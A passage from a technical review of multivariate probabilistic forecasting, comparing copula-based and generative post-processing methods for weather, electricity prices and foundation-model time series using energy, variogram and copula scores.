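The logarithmic score splits exactly into marginal terms and a copula term, −log c. If two forecasts have the same marginals, comparing their copula terms compares only their dependence. If the marginals differ, so do the PIT values, and the copula terms are not comparable. Suppose two temperatures are independent and standard normal, but the marginal forecasts have a standard deviation of 2. The PIT values then bunch around 0.5. A Gaussian copula with correlation 0.71 partly fits this bunching, so its copula term is 0.10 nats better than that of the correct independence copula.

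The log score can also favour a forecast that is worse for many users. When Yi and Seo lowered the limit on the covariance matrix in the original version of CLARA, the log score improved at every lead time, but the energy score worsened at five of the six. The CRPS for temperature, humidity and wind speed also worsened, by 1.1 to 2.3% on average. Accurately forecasting the close link between the two pressures greatly improves the log score but hardly affects the energy score.

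Ziel and Berk's marginal-copula score separates the two parts without a density:

1. Calculate the CRPS for each quantity, and add up the results.
2. Convert the samples into ranks between 0 and 1, which represent the forecast copula.
3. Calculate the energy score of these ranks against the vector of PIT values.
4. Average both scores over all forecasts, and multiply the two averages.

The combined score multiplies the CRPS by the copula score because the CRPS has units, such as degrees, and the copula score has none. It is provably strictly proper for continuous quantities if both parts are strictly proper and the PIT values come from the true marginals.

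In practice nobody knows the true marginals. If the PIT values are computed from the forecast's own marginals instead, an overly wide forecast can get a better copula score than the true distribution, again because its PIT values bunch around 0.5. Ziel and Berk therefore rank each quantity's PIT values across all N forecasts and replace each value with (2R − 1)/(2N), where R is its rank. As in GCA, ranking does not correct for an omitted predictor.

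Scoring the marginals and the dependence separately did not make wrong dependence easier to detect. In the study with errors of equal size, the combined score had average test statistics of about 2 to 5, lower than the energy score's 3 to 8. The combined score's advantage is that its two parts show whether the marginals or the dependence caused a poor result.

### What a fair comparison reports

A fair comparison starts with the CRPS and PIT histograms for each quantity, because differences in the marginals can dominate the energy score. The energy score comes next, computed with the same number of samples for every method and with random draws and evenly spaced quantiles treated alike. Otherwise, the sampling penalty could be as large as the effect of wrong dependence.

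A comparison of methods also needs a score that responds more strongly to dependence than the energy score does, such as the variogram score with p = 0.5 for related pairs, or the log score if all the methods provide densities. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) fits the same model once with the energy score and once with the variogram score, and treats different parameter estimates as a sign that the model's correlations may be wrong.

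Finally, researchers can test the dependence alone by holding the marginals fixed. They take equally many samples from a CGM and a copula-based method, keep only the ranks, and use each set of ranks to reorder the same marginal values. Any difference in the energy or variogram score then comes from the dependence. They should run the test twice, once with each method's marginals, because a copula fitted to one set of marginals may be wrong for another.

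## Evidence from weather forecast post-processing

Three studies have compared direct methods with copula-based ones on real weather observations, and in each the direct method had the best scores overall. But the direct methods changed the marginal forecasts as well as the dependence, so the overall scores do not show which change improved them.

### The German station study

Later work builds on the comparison by Chen and colleagues, who tested the CGM on 48-hour forecasts from the 50-member ECMWF ensemble. Their data cover every day from 2007 to 2016, with temperature at 419 German stations and wind speed at 198. They trained each method on data from 2007 to 2014, used 2015 to choose the CGM's settings, and scored the forecasts for 2016.

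Each experiment tested every method on a group of 5, 10 or 20 stations, made up of one station picked at random and its nearest neighbours. This was repeated 100 times for each group size and each variable. The four two-step benchmarks combined EMOS or DRN marginals with ECC or GCA. EMOS had separate coefficients for each station, and DRN used the same kinds of extra predictors as the CGM. The Schaake shuffle was left out because it did slightly worse than ECC in initial tests.

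The table shows mean scores for groups of ten stations, except the CRPS values, which are for the groups of five. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Temperature: CRPS | ES | VS | Wind speed: CRPS | ES | VS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | – | 4.22 | 39.0 | – | 3.67 | 39.7 |
| EMOS+ECC | 0.89 | 3.37 | 22.6 | 0.62 | 2.55 | 20.2 |
| EMOS+GCA | 0.89 | 3.37 | 21.0 | 0.62 | 2.53 | 19.0 |
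| DRN+ECC | 0.76 | 2.91 | 19.5 | 0.58 | 2.31 | 18.0 |
| DRN+GCA | 0.76 | 2.90 | 18.0 | 0.58 | 2.30 | 16.9 |
| CGM | 0.79 | 2.91 | 16.9 | 0.54 | 2.16 | 15.4 |

Basic calibration brings the largest improvement. Post-processing the raw ensemble with EMOS+ECC lowers the energy score by 20% for temperature and 31% for wind speed, and roughly halves the variogram score. The next table splits the remaining improvement into steps.

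| Change | Temperature: ES | VS | Wind speed: ES | VS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN instead of EMOS marginals, both with GCA | 14% lower | 14% lower | 9% lower | 11% lower |
| GCA instead of ECC, both with DRN marginals | No change | 8% lower | No change | 6% lower |
| CGM instead of DRN+GCA | No change | 6% lower | 6% lower | 9% lower |

For temperature, better marginals therefore improved the joint forecast more than replacing the copula with a generative network did. For wind speed, the two changes improved the forecast by similar amounts.

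The CGM's gain for wind speed comes partly from better marginal forecasts. Its CRPS is 7% better than DRN's, which is enough to explain the 6% gain in energy score and perhaps most of the 9% gain in variogram score. Chen and colleagues suggest that a truncated normal distribution fits wind speed less well than a normal distribution fits temperature, which would favour the CGM because it assumes no parametric distribution. But they also note that the choice among parametric distributions for wind speed usually makes little difference. The CGM may also benefit from using the predictors at every station in the group, whereas DRN uses only those at the station it is forecasting.

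The temperature results are better evidence that the CGM improves the modeling of dependence. Its CRPS is 4% worse than DRN's, but its variogram score is 6% better, even though worse marginals would normally worsen that score too.

The way each method produces its 50 samples also affects these comparisons. ECC uses evenly spaced quantiles, while GCA and the CGM use random draws, which make the energy score about 2% worse. GCA ties with ECC on that score, so it would probably do slightly better than ECC without this penalty. The same penalty may account for about half of the CGM's deficit in CRPS for temperature. COBASE, a method from Flos and colleagues that avoids the penalty, would have been a harder benchmark. It might have beaten the CGM on the energy score for temperature, although the penalty is too small to explain the CGM's lead on the variogram score.

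### How consistent the gains were

Chen and colleagues ran Diebold-Mariano tests for each group of stations. For temperature, with ten stations per group, the CGM had a significantly better variogram score than DRN+GCA in 84 of the 100 groups and was never significantly worse. On the energy score, it was better in seven groups and worse in two. For wind speed, it was significantly better in 99 groups on both scores.

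The 100 groups of ten draw on only 419 temperature stations or 198 wind stations, so many stations appear in several groups. Every group also shares the weather of 2016, so the tests are not independent. They show that the result holds across Germany in that year, but they are weaker evidence for other years.

The CGM's advantage over DRN+GCA was smaller in larger groups of stations. Its variogram score for temperature was 6.4% better with five stations but 3.6% better with 20, and for wind speed the gain fell from 9.6% to 7.3%. With 20 temperature stations, DRN+GCA had a significantly better energy score in 21 groups and the CGM in seven. Chen and colleagues see no clear trend with group size when they compare each method with EMOS+ECC, and three sizes are too few to establish one. One possible cause is that the CGM uses ten noise values regardless of group size. Chen and colleagues found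 that using more made almost no difference, but that result comes from groups of ten stations and may not hold for groups of 20.

### Scoring the dependence separately

Chen's thesis adds copula energy and variogram scores, which compare the dependence in the samples with the dependence among the PIT values. GCA was clearly better than ECC on these scores, and the CGM was about as good as GCA or slightly better. GCA, which uses a static correlation matrix of past forecast errors, therefore achieved much of the CGM's improvement over ECC in modeling dependence.

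DRN had slightly worse copula scores than EMOS, even though its marginals were much better. Copula scores are not strictly comparable when the marginals differ, so DRN's dependence was not necessarily worse. DRN's remaining errors may be less strongly related, and even a perfect forecast scores worse when dependence is weak. For two uniform quantities, the expected energy score of a perfect forecast is 0.26 if they are independent and 0.24 if they always move together. The same caution applies to the CGM.

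Rank histograms indicated that ECC made the samples at different stations too strongly correlated. The forecasts were on a half-degree grid, and Germany has about two of the temperature stations per grid box, so many neighbouring stations shared a box. For wind speed at five stations, EMOS+GCA and DRN+ECC had nearly identical variogram scores (4.00 and 4.01), so the excess correlation cancelled the benefit of DRN's better marginals.

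Chen also scored forecasts of extreme conditions, using thresholds of 17.5°C and 8 m/s, which 5% of the observations exceeded. One type of score replaces every value below the threshold with the threshold, so ordinary weather has little effect on the result. With ten wind stations, the CGM did better than DRN+GCA on this type, by 11% on the energy version and 16% on the variogram version. On a stricter type, which gives weight only to vectors in the extreme region, DRN+GCA did better by a similar margin. With 5 or 20 wind stations, the CGM did as well or better on the stricter type too, so one year probably had too few extreme events to show which method forecasts them better.

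A CGM with 500 samples generally had the best scores for extremes, but the benchmarks still had 50 samples, and GCA could also have produced 500.

### Training the CGM without extra predictors

The CGM differs from the EMOS-based benchmarks in both its inputs and its design. To separate the effects of these differences, Chen and colleagues trained a version that took only ensemble forecasts of the target variable as inputs. With ten stations, this version generally beat EMOS+ECC and EMOS+GCA. It usually did worse than the DRN-based methods, although on average it beat DRN+ECC on the variogram score for wind speed.

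The design therefore helps even without extra predictors. This may be partly because the reduced CGM still uses the forecasts for every station in the group, while EMOS calibrates each station using only its own forecast. But adding predictors to the marginals and keeping a simple copula usually helped more than generating the joint forecast directly without those predictors. The CGM needs both its design and the extra predictors to outperform DRN+GCA.

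The experiment doesn't show whether the extra predictors improve the forecast of dependence, which was the main argument for putting them into a joint model, because removing them from the whole network can affect both the marginals and the dependence. A more informative test would reorder the same DRN quantiles by the ranks of samples from two CGMs, one with the extra predictors and one without. For temperature, where DRN had the better marginals, reordering its quantiles by the full CGM's ranks might also give a better forecast than either method alone.

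### FMAP and a larger set of stations

Landry and colleagues tested FMAP, their flow-matching model, on a larger problem. Each joint forecast contains 244 values, covering temperature and wind gusts at 122 stations. The forecasts run up to five days ahead at six-hour intervals. The researchers trained FMAP on two decades of reforecasts, which are reruns of a weather model for past dates, and tested it on ECMWF forecasts from April 2017 to December 2018.

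The methods compared with FMAP included DRN+ECC, the FMAP researchers' own version of the CGM, a quantile network with ECC, and a member-by-member network. The quantile network outputs 51 quantiles for each station instead of the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The member-by-member network shifts and stretches the raw ensemble at each station. It keeps the members' ranks, as ECC does, but was trained on the joint energy score.

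In the table, the energy score covers all 244 values. The local variogram score covers each station and its close neighbours, in groups of five.

| Method | CRPS: temperature | CRPS: gusts | Energy score | Local VS: temperature | Local VS: gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble, bias removed | 0.96 | 1.20 | 21.60 | 1.15 | 1.90 |
| DRN+ECC | 0.80 | 1.04 | 18.82 | 1.78 | 2.21 |
| Quantile network+ECC | 0.79 | 1.04 | 18.60 | 1.19 | 1.75 |
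| Member-by-member network | 0.80 | 1.04 | 18.39 | 0.93 | 1.65 |
| CGM-type network | 0.79 | 1.04 | 18.36 | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| FMAP | 0.77 | 1.03 | 18.13 | 0.81 | 1.44 |

FMAP had the best result in every column. Its energy score was better than that of DRN+ECC by 3.7%, the quantile network with ECC by 2.5%, and the CGM-type network by 1.3%. These gains are no larger than its gains in CRPS for temperature, so they could come mostly from the marginals. The differences in variogram score were much larger. For gusts, FMAP's CRPS was only 1% better than its rivals', but its local variogram score was 13 to 35% better.

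Dependence does not account for all of that. DRN+ECC and the quantile network with ECC take their ranks from the same raw ensemble, so they differ only in their marginals, and their CRPS values are almost equal. Yet the quantile network's local variogram score is 33% better for temperature and 21% better for gusts. DRN+ECC did worse on this score than even the bias-corrected raw ensemble.

Such a result can arise when errors cancel between stations. Suppose that two forecasts are equally wide and each misses the temperature by 1°C at two stations. The first is too warm at both, so its difference between the stations is correct, while the second is too warm at one and too cold at the other, so its difference is 2°C out. Both forecasts have the same CRPS at each station, but the first has a better variogram score, even if their ranks are identical. The CGM's 6% gain for temperature in Germany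 could partly reflect this effect, although the copula scores provide some independent evidence that it models dependence better.

The member-by-member network is a better reference for judging FMAP's dependence because it keeps the ensemble's ranks but was trained with a joint score. FMAP's local variogram score was 13% better than the network's for both variables. This difference is probably closer to the benefit of learning new dependence, although FMAP's marginals were also slightly better.

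The member-by-member network also matched the CGM-type network on the energy score and clearly beat it on the variogram score. Preserving the ensemble's dependence therefore worked better here than learning it with that generative network. In Germany, however, the ensemble's ranks were the weakest source of dependence. This difference may arise because fewer stations share a grid box in the European data, where the stations are farther apart and the forecast grid is twice as fine.

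The result for the CGM-type network may not apply to the original CGM, which uses the same noise values for every station. The version by Landry and colleagues runs the network one station at a time, and their notation indexes the noise by station. If they drew new noise for each station, the sampled errors would be independent across stations given the predictors. That would be consistent with their finding that this network's wind-gust maps had too little variation at large spatial scales, while FMAP's matched the observations well at nearly all scales.

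FMAP does not need a large input ensemble. With eight members instead of 51, its energy score was only 0.8% worse, and with four it was 2.3% worse. It still produced 51 samples in both cases. Its samples were too close together at short lead times, although its advantage in energy score was largest there.

### A graph network trained on two scores

*A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing* (Lakatos, 2025) adds the variogram score to the training loss because the energy score responds weakly to errors in correlation. The network treats stations as points on a graph and links those less than 50 or 100 km apart, depending on the dataset. Each station's forecast uses its own inputs and an average of its neighbours' inputs. The network outputs a fixed number of joint samples without using random noise, so it must be retrained to produce more.

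The first dataset contains hourly solar irradiance forecasts up to 48 hours ahead for 18 stations in northern Chile in 2021. The forecasts come from an eight-member ensemble, and every method produced eight samples. The second dataset contains ECMWF visibility forecasts up to five days ahead for 30 stations in Germany, the Czech Republic and Poland in 2020 and 2021. Observers report visibility in 84 categories.

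For the copula-based benchmarks, Lakatos calibrated each station's forecast separately and then applied ECC or the Schaake shuffle. The best separate calibration for irradiance was a neural network trained on the CRPS, and for visibility it was a logistic regression for ordered categories. She also trained her graph network on the CRPS alone and on the energy score alone.

The table compares each method with the graph network trained on the energy score alone. Positive numbers mean a better score. The irradiance results cover daylight hours.

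| Method | Irradiance: VS | Visibility: ES | Visibility: VS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, ES and VS | +5.2% | +0.4% | +5.0% |
| Graph network, CRPS only | −2.2% | – | −26.8% |
| Separate calibration+ECC | −0.8% | −2.0% | +1.4% |
| Separate calibration+Schaake shuffle | +0.1% | −2.2% | +2.7% |
| Separate calibration, samples not reordered | −0.9% | −9.9% | −25.5% |

For irradiance, the combined loss also improved the energy score, by an average of 4% compared with training on the energy score alone. This can happen because a network trained to minimise a score on limited data may not achieve the best score on new data. Adding the variogram score may have helped the network learn dependence that it missed when trained on the energy score alone. For visibility, the energy score hardly changed, but the variogram score improved significantly at all 20 lead times.

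The network trained only on the energy score did not beat the copula-based methods in every case. For visibility, its variogram score was worse than those of both ECC and the Schaake shuffle. The network trained on the CRPS did far worse still, although it had the best marginals of all the methods. Unlike FGN, it did not learn realistic dependence from a marginal loss.

The network with the combined loss did better than the best copula-based benchmark on both datasets. For irradiance, its energy score was significantly better at 23 of 26 daytime lead times and its variogram score at 20. For visibility, its energy score was significantly better at 9 of 20 lead times and its variogram score at 14, and the network was never significantly worse.

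These results probably make the network look somewhat better than it is. Lakatos chose the weights of the two scores separately for each dataset, giving the energy score a weight of 0.9 for irradiance and 0.3 for visibility. She based the choice partly on how often the network was significantly better than the benchmarks, apparently over the same period as the final results. The network was also trained to minimise the two scores used to evaluate it, while the benchmarks were not. By contrast, the CGM's better variogram scores in Germany came from a network that was not trained on that score.

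### Using the network's ranks as a template

In the irradiance study, Lakatos also ran a test in which only the dependence changed. She took the eight separately calibrated values for each station and reordered them by the ranks of the graph network's samples for the same hour. She then compared the result with the same values ordered by ECC or the Schaake shuffle.

This swap isolates the effect of dependence because all three forecasts contain exactly the same values at each station. None can gain an advantage from errors in the marginals cancelling out, as could happen in the comparison of DRN with the quantile network.

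The forecast reordered by the graph network's ranks had a significantly better energy score than ECC at 20 of the 26 daytime lead times. Its variogram score was significantly better than the Schaake shuffle's at 17 lead times and never significantly worse. It also had the flattest of the rank histograms that Lakatos used to check dependence. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that a direct method can learn better dependence than these standard templates provide.

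The gain was small, however. The reordered forecast's variogram score was 1.3% better than that of the graph network trained on the energy score alone, compared with 0.1% better for the Schaake shuffle and 5.2% for the full graph network. Changing the ranks therefore achieved about a quarter of the full network's advantage over the shuffle. The rest came with the network's own values, even though their CRPS was slightly worse than that of the separately calibrated values. As with the quantile network and DRN, forecasts with similar CRPS can differ considerably in how well they capture contrasts between stations.

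The estimate of a quarter may understate the value of the learned dependence, because the network learned its ranks to suit its own marginals, not the ones they were applied to. The reverse swap, reordering the graph network's values by ECC or the Schaake shuffle, would help to show by how much, but Lakatos did not report it. She ran the original swap only for irradiance. Visibility would have been a more demanding case, since the choice of template affected its scores much more.

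### Untested rivals and conditions

None of the three studies includes a copula that learns from observations how dependence changes with the predictors, or a shuffle that selects past dates by their resemblance to the current forecast. The direct methods have beaten simple copula-based methods, but nobody has shown in these settings that they would also beat a conditional copula with equally good marginals, or newer two-step methods such as Lakatos's score-optimized copula coupling.

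The studies are also limited to temperature, wind, irradiance and visibility in parts of Europe and northern Chile, with test periods of less than two years. None covers rainfall, which matters most for floods and for which Landry and colleagues expect that FMAP may need special adaptations. All three concentrate on dependence between stations at a single time, so the results do not show which type of method a hydrologist should use to forecast total rain over a river basin during three days.

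In each study, the researchers' own method performed best. Researchers usually know their own method better and spend more time tuning it, and their reimplementation of a competing method can differ from the original in important ways, as may have happened with the CGM-type network. Chen and colleagues published their data and code, so other researchers could add a conditional copula with DRN marginals to the German comparison without collecting new observations.

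## Evidence from electricity prices and general time series

In the weather studies, a direct method had the best scores overall. But when Chen and colleagues applied the CGM to electricity prices, a simple method that resamples past forecast errors did about as well.

### Price paths in the German intraday market

Each joint forecast gives the average prices in the ten trading intervals before one delivery hour. The test period, from 13 March to 29 September 2019, has 200 days and 4,800 price paths.

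The two benchmarks come from *Trading on short-term path forecasts of intraday electricity prices* (Serafin, Marcjasz and Weron, 2022) and start from the same point forecasts. For each interval, a LASSO regression (a linear regression that drops weak predictors) selects from 102 inputs, such as recent prices, wind generation and demand.

The first benchmark, LQC, then adds two more stages. Quantile regression turns each point forecast into 99 percentiles, and a Gaussian copula joins the ten sets of percentiles. The second benchmark, the LASSO bootstrap, needs neither stage:

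1. Pick one of the previous 240 days at random.
2. Take the ten forecast errors for the same delivery hour on that day.
3. Add them to today's ten point forecasts to get one path, and repeat.

The ten errors occurred together, so the bootstrap keeps their dependence without a copula. The table shows mean scores for on-peak hours (8:00 to 19:00), with off-peak scores in brackets. Lower scores are better.

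| Score | CGM | LASSO bootstrap | LQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 10.30 (8.20) | 10.18 (8.04) | 10.86 (8.86) |
| DSS | 34.76 (29.82) | 38.43 (30.63) | 45.10 (39.05) |
| VS, p = 1 | 33.46 (30.43) | 34.06 (29.98) | 41.23 (34.96) |
| VS, p = 0.5 | 0.70 (0.64) | 0.70 (0.58) | 0.83 (0.73) |

LQC does worst on every score. The bootstrap has the best energy score and the CGM the best Dawid-Sebastiani score, while which of the two has the better variogram score depends on the time of day. Chen and colleagues conclude that the CGM captures dependence over time better, especially in on-peak hours. The variogram scores support this only weakly. With p = 1, the CGM is 2% better than the bootstrap on-peak and 2% worse off-peak.

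The CGM's lead may be clearer on the Dawid-Sebastiani score because the model scales its noise to how much prices have recently varied. The bootstrap draws its errors from the same 240 days whether the market is calm or volatile, so the spread of its paths barely changes from day to day. Chen and colleagues report that the bootstrap's worst Dawid-Sebastiani scores came in the hours with the largest forecast errors, where a fixed spread would do most harm.

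### Why the copula chain came last

LQC and the bootstrap use the same point forecasts, and both add dependence in a separate step. LQC's poor scores must therefore come from its percentiles, its copula or the way the two fit together, and not only from the use of separate steps.

Too little data for the copula is unlikely to explain why LQC scores worse than the bootstrap on-peak. LQC estimates ten variances and 45 covariances from 120 days. Estimating p parameters from n days loses about p/(2n) nats, which should worsen LQC's Dawid-Sebastiani score by roughly 0.5, but its on-peak score is 6.7 worse than the bootstrap's.

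The percentiles are a more likely cause, because prices in neighbouring intervals are closely related. Suppose two neighbouring prices have standard deviations of €10 and a correlation of 0.98. Their difference has a standard deviation of only €2. If quantile regression puts one median €1 too high, the error is a tenth of a standard deviation for that price but half a standard deviation for the difference. Ten separately estimated sets of percentiles can therefore produce good marginal forecasts but poor paths.

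The published formula for LQC also departs from a standard Gaussian copula. Like GCA, LQC converts past prices into normal values z, but it then draws new vectors using the covariance matrix of these values instead of their correlation matrix. A Gaussian copula needs variances of 1. Otherwise, Φ(Z) is not uniform, and the paths do not have the marginal distributions that quantile regression produced. If the past z values have a standard deviation of 1.25, about 30% of the draws fall outside the central 80% interval of the marginal forecast, instead of 20%. *Ensemble Forecasting for Intraday Electricity Prices* (2020), an earlier study of intraday price paths, uses a correlation matrix to join its quantile regressions.

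This departure may be harmless. A standard deviation above 1 means that past forecast percentiles were too close together, so the wider draws correct the spread if later forecasts have the same fault. The draws always have mean zero, so they do not correct bias. Rescaling the matrix in the public code would show which effect is larger.

The printed bootstrap formula is also odd, because it defines an error as the forecast minus the price and then adds it to the new forecast, which would double any bias instead of removing it. Subtracting the error would give the same spread and covariances.

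The CGM and the benchmarks also differed in how they were trained. Chen and colleagues trained the CGM once, on 630 days of data for all hours, and did not update it during the test. They refitted the benchmarks every day on shorter windows and estimated LQC's copula separately for each delivery hour. They found that LQC ranked differently than in the study by Serafin and colleagues, whose code contained a data-processing mistake.

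The CGM also had more detailed price information, including partial price paths for deliveries two and three hours before the target. As printed, the list of these inputs includes prices from after the forecast time, which a real forecast cannot use. The number of intervals suggests that the numbering runs backwards here, but anyone who reuses the model should check.

All three methods treat each delivery hour separately, although the trading sessions for different hours overlap. *Multivariate Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets* (2023) finds that modelling the dependence between these sessions improves forecasts for the German market. A producer who sells in every hour needs to account for that dependence to calculate the risk to the day's total revenue.

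### What the trading profits measure

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide when to sell one megawatt-hour for each delivery hour. Their main rule is a majority vote, which selects the interval that has the highest price in the most simulated paths. They measure profit on a scale where 0 means always selling at the lowest of the ten prices and 100 means always selling at the highest.

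The CGM reached 52.3 and the bootstrap 51.8. Always selling in the last interval, which needs no forecast, reached 50.3 because the highest price occurred there more often than in any other interval. LQC did worse than this rule. Selling immediately, three hours before delivery, reached 47.5. The CGM led the bootstrap by 0.5, a quarter of its 2.0 lead over always selling in the last interval.

These profits are weak evidence about dependence. A seller who must choose one interval in advance and wants the highest expected profit needs only the ten mean prices, which the marginal forecasts provide. The majority vote uses the joint distribution, but it can pick an interval that doesn't have the highest mean price. Suppose the price is always €50 in interval A, while in interval B it is €51 in 60% of the paths and €40 in the others. The vote chooses B, where the mean price is €46.60. A joint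 forecast would be more useful to a seller who can watch the price and decide at each interval whether to wait, since the chance of a better price later depends on the prices so far.

Under a second rule, the trader removes the paths with the most extreme high prices until a chosen share remains, then sells in the interval where the remaining paths reach their highest price. The CGM beat all the other methods when this share was between 25% and 75%, and the bootstrap did worse than always selling in the last interval. In practice, a trader would have to choose the share beforehand.

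### Pretrained models that forecast each step separately

Pretrained time series models have provided a wider comparison of copulas and generated paths. These models, also called foundation models, learn from a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. TiRex-2, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-3 produce quantiles for each future step, such as every tenth percentile, from the 10th to the 90th, of electricity demand in each of the next 24 hours. They do not specify how the hours depend on one another.

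*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) surveys time series foundation models and finds that two thirds produce only single values or a parametric distribution for each step. It also proves that, for any continuous marginals, different joint distributions can give path events different probabilities. The proof compares two extreme copulas, one where two values always rise together and another where one rises as the other falls.

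The same hourly forecasts can imply very different probabilities for the whole day. Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of exceeding its vibration limit in each of the next 24 hours. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. If the vibration is either above the limit all day or below it all day, the chance is 5%. If a breach in one hour makes breaches in other hours less likely, the chance can be as high as 100%.

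The expected total demand over a week is the sum of the daily means, whatever the dependence between days, but the chance that the total exceeds a warehouse's capacity depends on the joint distribution. Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise forecasters to evaluate weekly totals with scores for the separate days, which is enough only for the expected total.

Nine quantiles also leave the tails undefined. If 24 hourly values are independent, at least one exceeds its own 90% quantile on 92% of days, so a forecast of the daily peak depends heavily on how the forecaster extends the distribution beyond the 90% quantile.

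### Adding dependence without training

Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, use a Gaussian copula with a single parameter:

1. Calculate the correlation ρ between successive values in the series' history.
2. Set the correlation between future steps i and j to ρ to the power |i − j|.
3. Draw normal vectors with these correlations, and convert them into forecasts with the model's quantiles.

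If ρ = 0.9, adjacent steps have correlation 0.9 and steps ten apart have 0.35. Statisticians call this pattern AR(1), after the model in which each value depends directly only on the previous one.

The usual alternative to a copula is to generate each path one step at a time. In tests on 16 collections of economic, business and tourism series, copula paths generally had variogram scores at least as good as those of step-by-step paths, and often a better CRPS. Baron and colleagues attribute the better CRPS to errors that grow in step-by-step simulation as the model reuses its own output. Here the separate copula step reduced the propagation of errors, whereas Chen and colleagues expect such a step to increase it. On daily data, the copula was also 4 to 100 times as fast as step-by-step simulation, depending on the model.

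However, like the Schaake shuffle, ρ reflects dependence between the values, not between the forecast errors. Even if the series follows an AR(1) model with ρ = 0.9, the errors one and two steps ahead have a correlation of 0.9/√(1 + 0.9²) = 0.67. The correlation between neighbouring errors approaches 0.9 only at later steps. A strong daily cycle can also raise ρ, although a good marginal forecast already accounts for the cycle.

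Choi and colleagues extended the method to several series in their study of Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. They multiply the correlation over time by the correlation between the series. If two series have correlation 0.6 and ρ = 0.9, the correlation between one series today and the other series two days later is 0.6 × 0.9² ≈ 0.49. This product cannot represent a series that follows another with a delay.

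With 100 paths, adding both kinds of correlation improved the energy score by 2.5% over independence, and the CRPS for the highest value across all series and steps by 26%. A version of the Schaake shuffle, which takes its ranks from past stretches of the same series, improved these scores by 1.8% and 21%.

Almost all the gain from modeling dependence over time came from assuming that values persist. When Choi and colleagues replaced the estimated ρ with 0.9 for every series, the variogram score for pairs of times was 20.3% better than under independence, compared with 21.5% for the estimated values. The difference between these two improvements could easily be due to chance. Setting ρ to 0.5 improved the score by only 7.3%, so the correlation has to be high but doesn't have to be exact.

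Correlations between series helped less reliably. They improved the variogram score for pairs of series on 11 of the 14 tasks but made it 9% worse for weekly COVID-19 cases in the UK and 4% worse for quarterly US economic data. The three tasks with worse scores all had 164 or fewer historical observations. On the five tasks with 2,048 observations, the score improved by 7 to 14%. The historical correlations also did better than randomly reassigned ones on 12 tasks, which suggests that they contain information about which series move together.

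### Copula paths against generated paths

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such copulas with PathFM, a pretrained model that generates whole paths. Like FMAP, it uses flow matching, but a second training stage trains it to generate a path in one pass through the network instead of ten or more. A final stage also trains it on the CRPS.

Their benchmark, fps-bench, contains 94 forecasting tasks and uses six measures: an energy score for the path, an energy score for its step-by-step changes, a variogram score, and the CRPS for the path's total, its maximum and the time when it first crosses a threshold. The overall score is 0 for a forecast only as good as repeating the last season's values and 1 for a perfect forecast. The table shows results with 32 paths per forecast. For TimesFM-3, it shows the better result from two ways of extending the tails.

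| Model and source of dependence | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| PathFM, 300 million weights, generated paths | 0.546 |
| TimesFM-3, AR(1) copula | 0.545 |
| TimesFM-3, vine copula | 0.536 |
| TimesFM-3, blocks of past values | 0.526 |
| TimesFM-3, independence | 0.492 |
| TimesFM-3, same rank at every step | 0.474 |
| Sundial, generated paths | 0.401 |
| Toto-1.0, generated paths | 0.246 |

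PathFM and the AR(1) copula scored about the same. The 95% interval for their difference runs from −0.010 to 0.013, and it still includes zero with 2,000 paths. The more flexible vine copula did no better than the AR(1) copula. Generating paths directly did not guarantee a good result, since Sundial and Toto-1.0 both do this and neither scored well. Sundial's marginal forecasts were also much weaker than those of the leading models.

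Of the two leading methods, PathFM was better at forecasting maxima, with a score of 0.523 against 0.486, while TimesFM-3 with the copula was better at forecasting totals and threshold crossings. A grid operator worried about peak load might therefore prefer PathFM, while an engineer predicting when a machine will reach its limit might prefer TimesFM-3 with the copula.

TimesFM-3 had the better marginal forecasts, which suggests that PathFM matched its overall performance through better dependence. Yao and colleagues tested this by keeping all of PathFM's values at each step and changing only how they were combined into paths. PathFM's own paths scored 0.552, the AR(1) copula 0.532 and independence 0.467. PathFM's learned dependence was significantly better than the copula's, but the copula, with only one parameter, achieved about three quarters of PathFM's gain over independence.

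Yao and colleagues did not report the reverse test, which would use PathFM's ranks to reorder values from TimesFM-3. If the dependence PathFM learned works as well with other models' marginals as with its own, this combination could beat both leading models.

The gap between PathFM and TimesFM-3 with the copula was widest for short histories. With 64 past observations, PathFM scored 0.434 and the copula method 0.403, a significant difference. Yao and colleagues attribute this difference to the copula needing a long history to estimate ρ. But the marginal forecasts of both models also change when the history is shorter, and Choi and colleagues found that a fixed ρ of 0.9 works nearly as well as an estimated one. Repeating the test with a fixed ρ would show how much of the gap comes from estimating ρ.

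Yao and colleagues found that adding the energy score, a joint score, to PathFM's final training stage did not measurably change the benchmark score. Adding the CRPS for each path's mean and maximum made it slightly worse. PathFM had already learned its dependence through flow matching, so this result does not show how well the energy score would work as the only loss, as in the CGM.

PathFM and TimesFM-3 with a copula also nearly tied on dependence between series, and the difference was again not significant. On 35 tasks with several series, PathFM's variogram score for pairs of series was 0.141, where lower is better. TimesFM-3 scored 0.142 with a copula that covered both time and series, and 0.145 under independence.
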